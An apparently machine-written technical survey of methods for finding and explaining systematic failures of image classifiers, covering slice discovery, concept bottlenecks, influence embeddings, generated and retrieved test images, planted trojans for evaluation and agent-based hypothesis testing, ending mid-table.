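An outside embedding can be useful even if it wasn't trained on text. Eyuboglu and colleagues found no difference between CLIP and BiT, a large network trained only on images, when they examined real classifiers. CLIP was 9 points better with simulated classifiers, whose errors they could control exactly. Jain and colleagues got only slightly worse results with an ordinary ImageNet network than with CLIP. Training on a broad set of other images may be enough to find a group, and the link to text makes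 it possible to name the group automatically.

Embeddings from an outside model are less reliable when the images are unlike those it was trained on. Plumb and colleagues planted failures in classifiers of simple coloured shapes. Spotlight, which uses the classifier's own embedding, found 79% of them, and Domino, which uses CLIP, found 64%. On everyday photographs, Domino found 38% and Spotlight 14%, partly because CLIP suits such pictures. Methods that used the classifier's own embedding were also less affected by whether a failure involved colour, texture or an extra object. PlaneSpot uses that embedding too, and it found the most failures on both kinds of image, so the choice of embedding only partly explains the differences between methods.

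Specialised fields may have no suitable outside embedding to download. Eyuboglu and colleagues expected CLIP to represent X-rays poorly, so they trained medical versions on pairs of chest X-rays and radiologists' reports, using 89,651 pairs for one version. A hospital with an unusual type of scan would need a similar archive of scans and reports to do the same. Without one, it could still run PlaneSpot on the classifier's own embedding and ask a radiologist to describe the clusters.

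## Does the description of a failing group name the cause?

Many of the methods described so far use a second model, such as CLIP or a captioning model, to describe what the images in a failing group have in common. This description may not explain why the classifier got them wrong, because the second model has no information about how the classifier reached its answers.

Suppose that half the night photographs in the bicycle example are blurred because cameras use longer exposures in the dark.

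| Photographs | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, blurred | 50 | 38 | 76% |
| Night, sharp | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Daylight, blurred | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Daylight, sharp | 890 | 3 | 0.3% |

"Taken at night" correctly describes a slice with an error rate of 40%, but most of the errors occur on blurry photographs. A developer who collected sharp night photographs would probably fix very little. Captions are also more likely to mention night than blur, because people who write them rarely describe blur.

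### Bias-to-Text

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, introduced a method called Bias-to-Text. A captioning model describes the images of a class that the classifier got wrong, and a standard algorithm extracts keywords from the captions. CLIP then scores each keyword a:

score(a) = sim(a, wrong images) − sim(a, correct images)

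Here sim is the average similarity between the keyword's embedding and the images' embeddings. As in Domino's naming step, the subtraction removes words that fit the whole class. On Waterbirds, the benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water, "bird" scored about zero for the waterbird class and "bamboo" scored 2.85.

Unlike Domino, Bias-to-Text takes its words from the captions, so it can return a word that nobody thought to list. It returned "flower" for ants that a classifier mistook for bees, and "cave" for wardrobes that a classifier failed to recognise in photographs from low-income countries, apparently because the wardrobes stood in dark places. The main keywords were also stable across five captioning models, which all produced "man" for misclassified blond people and "forest" for misclassified waterbirds.

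The keywords are useful for repairing the classifier. Kim and colleagues used them to sort the training images into groups with CLIP, then retrained the classifier to reduce its loss on the worst group. Accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds rose from 62.6% to 90.7%, about the same as the 89.9% achieved with the dataset's own group labels. *UNBOX* (2026) reached 88.6% with a similar repair, although its search for the failing groups used only the classifier's output probabilities.

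These repairs show that the keywords pick out the right images, but a description can do that without naming the cause. Kim and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's performance on images that match the keyword. But they calculated both the score and the performance from CLIP's similarities between images and keywords, so a strong correlation was almost inevitable.

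A keyword can be far from the cause of a failure. In one example from Kim and colleagues, the keyword was "bee" for ImageNet pictures labelled "fly" that the classifier called "bee". The pictures did show bees, so the apparent errors came from incorrect labels. They leave the final judgement to the user, and warn that captioning models may produce little useful text about medical or satellite images.

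### CB-SLICE and concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model makes errors easier to trace because it has two parts. A concept encoder estimates the probability that each concept on a fixed list, such as "medium size" or "black bill", is present in the image. A label predictor then predicts the class from the concepts alone. A person can change a concept from "yes" to "no" and see whether the predicted class changes.

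Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use interventions to find and describe failure modes. They start with only the validation images that the model misclassified, and score each concept by how much it could change the answer:

T = (1 − ĉ) × D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉ × D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ)

Here ĉ is the model's probability that the concept is present, ŷ is its original class probabilities, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the class probabilities after setting the concept to "no" and "yes", respectively. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

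Suppose the encoder gives "medium size" a probability of 0.6, so the label predictor receives "yes" and gives "waterbird" a probability of 90%. Setting the concept to "yes" changes nothing. If setting it to "no" cuts the probability of "waterbird" to 20%, the divergence is 1.36 and the score is 0.4 × 1.36 = 0.55. A concept that would move the probability only from 90% to 88% scores less than 0.001. A drawback of the formula is that it relies on the model's own confidence. If the encoder were 99% sure of "medium size", the score would fall to 0.014, even if the bird was actually small and this mistake caused the wrong prediction.

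CB-SLICE keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts for each class and clusters the misclassified images using only those concepts. It favours slices whose images share the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. To describe a slice, it intervenes on each concept again and measures how much the images' slice membership changes. The concepts with the largest effect become the keywords, each listed with the model's prediction and whether that prediction was correct.

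A model can fail in two ways that a caption would not distinguish. In a test of adding two handwritten digits, one failing group contained 3s that the encoder had read as 2s. In another, the encoder had correctly read both digits as 1s, but the label predictor still gave the wrong sum. In training, 90% of the pairs of 1s had been coloured red, and the model failed on pairs that weren't red. Clearer examples of the digit 3 might fix the first problem, while the second calls for more pairs of 1s in other colours.

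### How well CB-SLICE works

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with Domino on Waterbirds and on CelebA, where the task was to tell men from women. They trained the two parts of the concept bottleneck model either in sequence or jointly. The table gives precision at 10 and the share of the whole matched slice that belonged to the true failing group.

| Dataset and training | Precision at 10, Domino | Precision at 10, CB-SLICE | Share of slice, Domino | Share of slice, CB-SLICE |
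|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, sequential | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Waterbirds, joint | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| CelebA, sequential | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| CelebA, joint | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

CB-SLICE did better throughout, but the comparison favours it in two ways. Its list of concepts included the failing attributes, such as background and blond hair. It also clusters only errors, which Konforti and colleagues consider a likely reason for its advantage. Clustering only errors could have a large effect. The published accuracies for the jointly trained Waterbirds model imply that about 30 of the 38 misclassified landbirds and 41 of the 57 misclassified waterbirds were on water. Picking errors at random from each class would therefore give an average precision of about 0.53 for the two failing groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

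Researchers usually describe this failure as "landbirds on water", which names only part of the cause. The two concept bottleneck models classified 81% to 82% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone was usually not enough to cause an error. CB-SLICE found a slice in which the model had called landbirds waterbirds after wrongly predicting "medium size". In the dataset, about 94% of medium-sized birds were waterbirds, and almost all medium-sized birds with a lake behind them were, so the wrong size and the lake were together strong evidence for "waterbird".

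The background matters a great deal, but it doesn't determine on its own whether the model fails. The models were over 99% accurate on landbirds on land, so their error rate on landbirds was many times higher on water. The background may also have caused the mistake about size, because the encoder processes the whole image and could have learned that birds on water tend to be medium-sized. Intervening on "medium size" shows how the concept affects the predicted class, but not why the encoder got the concept wrong.

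CB-SLICE also takes a lot of work to set up. It needs a label for every concept on every image, with 116 concepts for Waterbirds and 39 for CelebA. The cat and dog photographs had no such labels, so the team used CLIP to assign them, which makes the method rely on an outside model again.

The method also works only on concept bottleneck models. A developer with an ordinary network would have to train a second model, which might fail on different images, so an explanation of its failures might not apply to the network the developer plans to release. On CelebA, an ordinary network classified 95.6% of blond men correctly, compared with 76.9% and 69.8% for the two concept bottleneck models.

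### Influence embeddings

Another way to look for a cause is to find the training images that led to an error. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) defines a coherent slice as one whose predictions are "wrong for the same reason", meaning the same training images influenced them.

They measure influence with a formula that estimates how much the loss on a test image z would change if the network were retrained without the training image z′:

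I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on z changes with each of the network's weights, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. The method gives each image an influence embedding, usually of 100 numbers, because a list of every training image's influence on a test image would be very long. The product of two embeddings approximates the influence of one image on the other. The method then groups the test images with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

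A simplified case shows what ends up together. If only the network's last layer counts, and the curvature is ignored, the similarity of two test images is

[(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × (x · x′)

where y is the correct label written as ones and zeros, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and x is the image's embedding from the network. If the bicycle classifier gives "bicycle" a probability of only 0.2 on two photographs that contain one, y − p is (0.8, −0.8) for both, and the first factor is 1.28. For a missed bicycle and an equally confident false alarm, it is −1.28. The method therefore tends to separate different kinds of mistake without a setting like Domino's γ.

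On the benchmark that Eyuboglu and colleagues built, it outperformed Domino on both kinds of image. These are the figures for precision at 10:

| Cause of the failure | Everyday photographs, Domino | Everyday photographs, influence embeddings | Medical images, Domino | Medical images, influence embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare group | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Spurious correlation | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
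| Wrong labels | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

On a version of Plumb and colleagues' test with simple shapes, it found 91% of the planted failures, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot. However, its false discovery rate was 15%, about twice PlaneSpot's 7%.

Errors with the same cause can look different. One slice of ImageNet errors contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks, which would be hard for a captioning model to describe in one phrase. Wang and colleagues looked at the slice's "opponents", the training images that most increased the loss on it. All the opponents they displayed contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. That resemblance is a plausible explanation for the errors, but it is based on someone's interpretation of four pictures.

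The team also tested planted cues, as Adebayo and colleagues had done with heatmaps. They added a tag, stripes or blur to all the training X-rays of children in mid-puberty and left the test images clean. For each cue, the worst slice consisted of mid-puberty X-rays, and about 80% of its opponents were training images with the cue. The method worked even with blur, which the heatmaps had missed. But every training image of that class contained the cue, so these images could equally have been opponents because of their class. The user still had to look at the opponents and notice what was odd. The method also requires the training data and the network's weights, which a customer testing a commercial product would rarely have.

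### Radiology reports and metadata

Hospitals often have a description of each image without needing a captioning model. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* uses radiology reports and metadata, such as the direction of the X-ray beam, to find and describe failures. It embeds the image, report and metadata with the same medical vision-language model, joins the embeddings and runs Domino's clustering on the result.

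To describe a slice, the framework looks for words that are more distinctive of its errors than of correctly classified images from the same class:

DS(t) = μ_err(t) − μ_ref(t)

Here μ is the average TF-IDF score of word t. TF-IDF is high when a word is frequent in one text but uncommon across the collection. A CLIP-style comparison then checks whether the word fits the failing images better than the images the model gets right.

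The researchers planted three failures in chest X-ray classifiers. In the first, medical devices were correlated with the absence of a collapsed lung. In the second, side views of enlarged hearts were rare in the training data. In the third, 30% of the positive labels on frontal views were wrong. They repeated each test 100 times with different samples of 1,000 training and 300 test images. The table shows the average precision at 10 for some of the combinations they tried.

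| Information used | Spurious correlation | Rare view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| All errors, without clustering | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Adding metadata to the image helped in all three tests, but adding everything did not. The metadata score of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks because the metadata records the view, so a developer could have compared error rates by view without clustering. With wrong labels, the image alone did no better than treating all the errors as one group. In one preliminary run, clustering only the misclassified images more than doubled precision for every combination except metadata alone, which supports the idea that CB-SLICE benefits from doing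 the same.

The words for the first two failures were sensible, including "tube", "line" and "lateral". For the third, the most consistent word was "portable". Staff use portable machines for patients who can't easily be moved, and those X-rays are usually frontal, so the word was a clue to the planted group. A developer who took it literally might blame the machine or how ill the patients were. Even "frontal view" would have described the group without naming the cause, which was the wrong labels.

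### Features inside the model

Several recent methods start from the features a model uses internally and work towards its errors. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) gives every neuron a searchable description. The method collects the image patches that activate a neuron most, embeds them with a model such as CLIP and averages the embeddings. It also measures how much each neuron contributes to a prediction. The words still come from an outside model, but they describe parts of the classifier that measurably contribute to its predictions.

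For an ImageNet classifier, the neurons relevant to "ox" included ones for palm trees, carts and Indian people. The team tested these cues on generated pictures without an ox. The classifier's "ox" scores were almost always lower for pictures with only one cue than for real ox pictures (AUC above 0.98). When all three cues appeared together, "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers for more than half the pictures, and the AUC fell to 0.91. A list of relevant neurons would not have shown that the cues had to occur together to have this effect.

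A second test examined a melanoma detector that used red skin, sticking plasters and rulers as cues. Dreyer and colleagues removed 40 neurons they had linked to such cues from a layer of 512. The detector remained highly sensitive to the cues, and adding a red tint still cut accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%. Neurons other than the labelled ones evidently carried the information too. Retraining on images with randomly added artefacts worked much better.

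Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these by rewriting a layer's activations x as a much longer list f(x) in which most entries are zero. It learns to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x))

where x̂ is its reconstruction of x, and S is a penalty for having many active features. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the features for experiments. They change one feature, reconstruct the activations, add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, and compare the model's output before and after. When they changed features for bird markings, the predicted species changed as expected.

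Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, connect such features to errors. They compared the 1,000 features most often active when CLIP was right with the 1,000 most often active when it was wrong. For correct answers, 703 were specific to particular classes, compared with 586 for errors on unaltered images. The rest were ambiguous or related to style. The features also helped predict which answers were wrong, with an AUC of 0.81 on ImageNet. However, the method works on one image at a time and doesn't return slices, and a loss of class-specific features may be a symptom of an error as much as its cause. In one example, switching off features linked to "automobile" changed the answer to the correct one, "truck".

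A feature that is often active when a model fails may have little effect on the failure. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes this point for language models, where a stronger statistical link between a feature and a behaviour doesn't guarantee that changing the feature will have a larger effect. A feature's name can be wrong for similar reasons. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) finds that the images that activate a vision feature show the contexts in which it occurs, while images reconstructed with the feature turned up or down help isolate what it represents.

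### Changing only the named attribute

The direct way to test a causal claim is to change the named attribute, keep everything else the same and see whether the errors follow. In the bicycle example, a developer could make two copies of each of the 890 sharp daylight photographs, one darkened and one blurred. For each change,

effect = error rate after the change − error rate before

If the error rate rose from 0.3% to 2% on the darkened copies and to 65% on the blurred ones, blur would be the better explanation, even though "night" described the failing slice correctly. The developer should also try the opposite change. If brightening the failing night photographs doesn't fix the errors but replacing them with sharp pictures of the same scenes does, the case for blur is stronger.

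*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this process. Its agent, built on a language model, proposes an attribute, generates or edits images to test it, and revises the proposal if the classifier's scores don't fit. In one case, the agent first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears better in educational settings. New images showed that the scores depended more on whether a child was interacting with the bear, so the agent narrowed its explanation. It also found that CLIP relied on classrooms to recognise teachers. The agent's final check compares newly generated images with and without the attribute. This is weaker evidence than comparing two versions of the same photograph, because the generated images can differ in other ways too.

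Changing an image can show that a classifier depends on an attribute, but not whether the labels are right. For the bees labelled "fly" and the X-rays with altered labels, someone has to recheck the labels before blaming the model.

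## How are failures found that no test image shows?

The methods described so far search a fixed set of labelled images, so they can find a failure only if the set contains examples of it. A bicycle classifier might be useless in fog, but a test set with no foggy photographs would contain no such errors to cluster or describe. Rare conditions cause almost the same problem. If one street photograph in 10,000 shows fog, a test set of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. HiBug2 considers only slices of at least ten images, and a developer would need around 100,000 photographs to expect ten foggy ones.

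An early method, *Defuse*, trained an image generator on the classifier's own training data and used it to vary images in ways that made the classifier stop recognising them. Later methods rely on models trained on much broader collections. They use phrases in place of the missing images, search for such images among billions of pictures, generate them, or work backwards from a particular answer to an image that makes the network give it.

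### Testing a classifier with phrases

Some classifiers use CLIP's image network to turn an image into an embedding, then a small network to turn the embedding into an answer. Since CLIP embeds text in the same space, a developer can give the small network a phrase's embedding instead of an image's. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to predict failures on images that nobody has collected.

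It isn't obvious that this should work, because CLIP's image and text embeddings form two separate clusters. Let x be the embedding of an image and y that of its caption. The team found that x ≈ y + g, where the gap g is roughly the same for every pair. A linear classifier with weights w therefore gives the image the score

w · x ≈ w · y + w · g

The gap is almost perpendicular to the directions in which images differ from each other. The team proved that, under these conditions, a linear classifier trained with a regularised squared loss also ends up perpendicular to the gap. The last term is then zero, so the phrase gets the same score as the image. Real classifiers come fairly close to this. On photographs labelled for 80 kinds of object, a classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.68 with images and 0.54 with captions. Subtracting the average embedding from each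 type of input raised the caption score to 0.62.

To look for failures, the user lists attributes, such as bird species and places, and a program combines them into phrases. The classifier's average probability for the correct class then serves as a prediction of its accuracy on real images. The table shows some results for Waterbirds and for a set of coloured shapes whose training images contained only orange triangles and green squares.

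| Slice | Accuracy predicted from text | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Green triangles | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| Orange squares | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| Pink triangles | 50.4% | 98.6% |
| Red triangles | 56.5% | 99.5% |

The predictions for birds were very close, and the method identified the two worst groups of shapes. But it also wrongly flagged pink and red triangles. Zhang and colleagues count pink triangles as a correct discovery because the classifier was not trained on any, although it recognised nearly all of them. A low score for a phrase is therefore a reason to collect matching images and check whether the classifier fails on them.

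Phrases predicted real performance better than generated pictures did. Across all the slices in each of three datasets, text scores had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.79 with real performance, compared with 0.53 to 0.59 for 20 pictures per slice from an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Further training on text about the failing slices also raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 32.3% to 55.6%.

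The method works only on classifiers built on a shared image-text space. It also works poorly for properties that are hard to put into words, such as texture or an object's orientation.

### Searching billions of images

Images of a condition missing from the test set may be easy to find elsewhere. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdaVision, which searches LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves the images closest to that phrase. The model being tested processes them, and the user marks a few of its answers as right, wrong or off-topic.

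The next search combines the topic with the failures found so far. AdaVision mixes the embeddings of up to three relevant images, preferably failures, into a single embedding qᵢ. If qₜ is the embedding of the topic and α is the angle between the two, the new query is

q = [sin((1 − λ)α) qᵢ + sin(λα) qₜ] / sin α

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. A value near 1 keeps the search close to the phrase, and a value near 0 brings up images that resemble earlier failures. If the first failures show stop signs in snow, later rounds will tend to return more snow. A small classifier, retrained after each round, puts likely failures first, and the language model GPT-3 suggests new topics.

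Forty people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field tried AdaVision for 15 to 20 minutes, and also tried a version that searched by phrase alone. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve of them found at least two distinct faults with it, while only one did with the simpler version. Participants found that Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow, and that a large ImageNet classifier classified a kitchen countertop as a microwave.

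Gao and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions predicted failures on new images. For six ImageNet classes, they took five descriptions per class from AdaVision and from two versions of Domino, retrieved images for each description and checked the answers by hand. The table shows the average failure rates.

| Source of the description | Large classifier (ViT-H/14) | Older classifier (ResNet-50) |
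|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, two versions | 7.3% and 8.6% | 20.4% and 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

These figures leave out Domino's nonsensical descriptions, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", which made up a third of one version's output and over 60% of the other's. The comparison favours AdaVision in some respects. Its five topics were the ones with the most failures in a session, and one of the researchers ran the sessions for two of the six classes. It also had billions of images to search, while Domino had only ImageNet's validation set. Searching beyond a fixed dataset is largely the point of AdaVision, but it means the result doesn't show that people are better than clustering at analysing the same data.

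The failures also appeared outside LAION-5B. The large classifier was 72.6% accurate on fresh LAION images of the 30 topics and 76.7% accurate on images from a Google search. After further training on 600 of the images found with AdaVision, its accuracy on the Google images rose to 90.6%, compared with 82.9% after training on the same number of ordinary pictures of the six classes. Its overall ImageNet accuracy didn't change.

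AdaVision can retrieve only what people have photographed and put online. Gao and colleagues warn that LAION-5B may be unsuitable for medical and satellite images, and that CLIP's searches get worse as the description gets more complicated.

### Generating the missing pictures

An image generator can draw a scene that no collection contains. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, use one to search for failures without a list of suspected causes:

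1. The generator draws many pictures of one class from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)".
2. The method keeps the pictures that the classifier gets badly wrong and groups similar ones.
3. A captioning model describes each group.
4. The generator draws new pictures from the description. If the failure rate is higher than for the plain prompt, the description is a candidate failure mode.
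5. The method shortens the description and tests it again to find which part matters.

The team applied this to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, looking for one particular mistake in each of three classes.

| Class | Condition found | All failures, plain prompt | All failures, with condition | Particular mistake, plain prompt | Particular mistake, with condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | On a flower | 0.48% | 4.11% | Bee, 0.0014% | Bee, 0.72% |
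| Crayfish | In a net | 0.93% | 6.31% | Chain-link fence, 0.00047% | Chain-link fence, 1.73% |
| Persian cat | Green background | 0.11% | 0.64% | Snow leopard, 0.00022% | Snow leopard, 0.0032% |

The relative increases are large, about 3,700-fold for the crayfish, but mainly because the starting rates were so low. It took 9.1 million pictures to measure the rate for cats with the plain prompt.

The search also missed a worse condition, snow. When the researchers asked the generator for Persian cats in snow, the classifier mistook them for snow leopards five times as often as it did cats on a green background, and its total failure rate was 8.15%. Generators draw typical scenes unless asked for something else, so a search that begins with a plain prompt can still overlook rare conditions.

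PromptAttack avoids this by explicitly prompting for unusual scenes. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) start from an operational design domain. For pictures of minivans, they chose five attributes: viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. These gave 18,720 combinations, too many to generate images of them all.

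They therefore used combinatorial testing, a technique from software engineering. It selects a smaller set of combinations in which every possible choice of values for any three attributes appears at least once. For example, the set includes every combination of colour, weather and background, but not each of these with every viewpoint and size. This reduced the search to 1,230 combinations, with 16 pictures of each.

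One of the worst prompts was "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". The classifier ViT-B/16 labelled 300 out of 1,000 pictures generated from it as snowplows. It performed well when only one attribute was unusual, so a search that changed one attribute at a time would have missed the failure. Metzen and colleagues suggest that this happens because snowplows are often orange and photographed in snow, and a rear view doesn't show whether the vehicle has a plow. In a separate search over people's age, gender, region and hair, another classifier labelled up to 25% of the pictures as apes in some subgroups, including older African men with long hair.

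### Editing a real photograph

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edits real photographs to change only one attribute at a time. A captioning model describes the photograph, and a language model changes one part of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture. An image generator then makes the same change to the photograph. Filters discard edits that alter the photograph's class or don't match the new caption.

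In one example, an image generator given an edited caption changed the huskies in front of a dog sled to schnauzers, and a classifier no longer recognised the sled. The experiment covered four models and 15 ImageNet classes known for misleading cues. As a control, the photographs were also passed through the generator with their captions unchanged, to check whether the processing alone caused errors.

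| Model | Original photographs | Processed but unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% |

Processing alone made almost no difference, so the drop isn't due to a general artificial look. Incorrect labels are a more serious concern. Fifteen people reviewed 50 edited pictures and judged that the original label was still plausible for 95% of them. Prabhu and colleagues treat this as reassuring, but the remaining 5% matters because the drops in accuracy are also small. If 5% of the pictures no longer show the labelled object, a model that is normally 80% accurate will lose about four points even if the edits cause no other errors. That could explain most of the loss for ResNet-50 and all of it for ConvNeXt, but less than half for CLIP.

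Changes to the background had the largest effect on the models, but reviewers rated them the least successful edits because the generator sometimes altered the wrong part of the picture. Other edits changed more than one thing. When the caption changed from "woman" to "lifeguard", the person in the picture also became muscular and appeared to be a different gender. LANCE's evidence for a particular failure that someone has checked is therefore more convincing than its overall accuracy figures.

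### Working backwards from the network

Feature synthesis starts with the network under test and needs no photographs of the failure. In its simplest form, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts an image x to solve

max over x of F(x) − R(x)

where F is the network's score for a chosen class and R is a penalty that discourages meaningless noise. If a network gives the answer "cicada" whenever it sees a fork, the image that maximises its "cicada" score may contain something like a fork.

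In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues tested whether people could use such images to find faults. They planted 12 faults, known as trojans, in an ImageNet network by altering a small share of its training data. Small pictures pasted into the image, such as a smiley face, triggered four of the faults. Textures applied to the whole image, such as elephant skin, triggered another four, and ordinary objects, such as a fork, triggered the rest. The pictures and textures worked 82% to 100% of the time, and the ordinary objects 31% to 43%.

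The team compared seven existing synthesis methods and two new ones. For each method, 100 people looked at the synthetic images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. On average, no method helped people find the trigger more than half the time, and none worked for textures. Another group saw the images from all nine methods and did slightly better than any group that saw images from only one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. One of the best methods, SNAFUE, looks for pieces of natural images that affect the network in the same way as the synthetic ones, since real objects are easier to name.

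Heatmaps did poorly on the much easier task of locating the pasted trigger in an image that contained it. Most of the 16 attribution methods tested struggled to beat a simple edge detector. But the survey probably makes synthesis look more useful than it would be in practice. Respondents chose from eight options that included the right answer, and a developer has no such list. Casper and colleagues also note that networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly.

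More recent methods replace the abstract images with realistic ones. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the words of a prompt instead of the pixels. A language model fills in the blanks in a sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from the sentence, and the classifier gives the image a probability p for the chosen class. The method then changes the language model's input to reduce −log p, which leads to words whose images get a higher p. Finally, a vision-language model examines the images and writes a report on the features the classifier seems to rely on.

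In one study, 100 people compared pictures from DEXTER and an earlier method, DiffExplainer, with heatmaps of real images. DEXTER's pictures more often matched the heatmaps in meaning or context, and DiffExplainer's in shape, texture or colour. This kind of search shows what raises a class's score, such as water for a waterbird. A developer still has to measure how often the classifier fails when the cue is missing or appears with another class.

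### Agents that test their own hypotheses

The agent by Li and colleagues that investigated teddy bears in the previous section combines several of these techniques. It can generate and edit pictures, retrieve the photographs that a model scores highest, and write programs to compare the scores. It usually settles on an explanation after two to four rounds of experiments. When the team applied it to YOLOv8, an object detector, the agent found that YOLOv8 relied on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. It also found that YOLOv8 recognised cyclists more readily from behind or at an angle.

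To measure how well the agent works, Li and colleagues built 130 models with 18 kinds of known dependencies. Each combined an object detector with a second model that checked for an attribute, such as a beach behind a bird, and lowered the detector's score if the attribute was missing. A language model then compared the agent's explanations with those of three simpler methods. When the dependencies were strong, it judged the agent's explanation closer to the truth about 60% of the time, a modest advantage. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model, so a current one might do better.

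The agent had more trouble with combinations of attributes. It found both attributes in four out of five models that required them together, such as a bench detector that needed wood and a beach. In models where either attribute was enough, it found both only once in five attempts. Li and colleagues think it tends to stop after finding the first. A version of the agent that didn't check its own conclusions never found both attributes in either kind of model.

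An agent also depends on its tools. When the researchers secretly blanked out half of the agent's prompts to the image generator, the agent detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials. A consistent bias is harder to detect. The generator almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie", so the agent had little chance to discover that a tie detector depended on the wearer being male. It still found this dependency, but needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men.

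### Is the classifier wrong, or the picture?

All the methods that use generated images face the objection that the picture may be at fault. Suppose that a bicycle classifier has a true error rate e of 2% in fog, and that the generator leaves the bicycle out of a share g = 20% of the foggy pictures. If the classifier correctly reports no bicycle in those, the test counts every one of them as an error, and the measured error rate is

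(1 − g)e + g = 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 = 21.6%

The classifier would appear to have a serious weakness in fog that is almost entirely the generator's.

Wiles and colleagues found that their generator drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time when the prompt was unambiguous, and that complicated prompts made mistakes more likely. For example, a prompt for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon produced a picture with no visible saltshaker. A failure rate of 0.64%, like the one for cats on a green background, is lower than the generator's own error rate, so it is weak evidence of a fault in the vision model until someone has checked the pictures.

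Image generators are particularly likely to draw unusual combinations incorrectly. In *FailureAtlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found over 247,000 groups of prompts that Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws incorrectly, and linked these failures to concepts that are scarce in its training data. PromptAttack uses the same version of Stable Diffusion and searches for rare combinations. In *FineGRAIN* (2025), people graded five generators on 27 ways of failing to follow a prompt, including wrong text in the picture and reversed roles, such as a unicorn riding a man. *Symbal* (2026) found that captioning models also make recurring mistakes. It detected them in the captions of four models, with each mistake associated with a particular visual feature, so a pipeline like the one by Wiles and colleagues could repeatedly misdescribe one kind of failure.

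PromptAttack ranks each combination by the median score of its 16 pictures, so a few bad ones have little effect. This doesn't help if most of the pictures are wrong, and Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that only a person can reliably detect that. How closely the pictures follow the prompt seems to matter more than how realistic they look. In a test with planted failures, PromptAttack worked well even with crude, quickly generated pictures, and it did better with Stable Diffusion 1.5 than with two later versions that followed prompts less faithfully.

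Another check is to show the same pictures to a different classifier. VGG16, an older network, labelled 25% of the orange minivans as snowplows, while the newer ConvNeXt-B did so for only 1%, so most of the pictures must have shown recognisable minivans. Wiles and colleagues repeated their test with other generators. With 30 pictures per prompt from DALL·E 2, the number of flies labelled as bees rose from zero to nine when the prompt mentioned a flower. This rules out a quirk of one generator, but several generators could still share a fault that produces the same result.

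Real photographs are the most direct test. Both teams searched for photographs that matched their descriptions, with these results:

| Mistake | Generated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Fly on a flower labelled "bee" | 0.72% | 2 of 30 |
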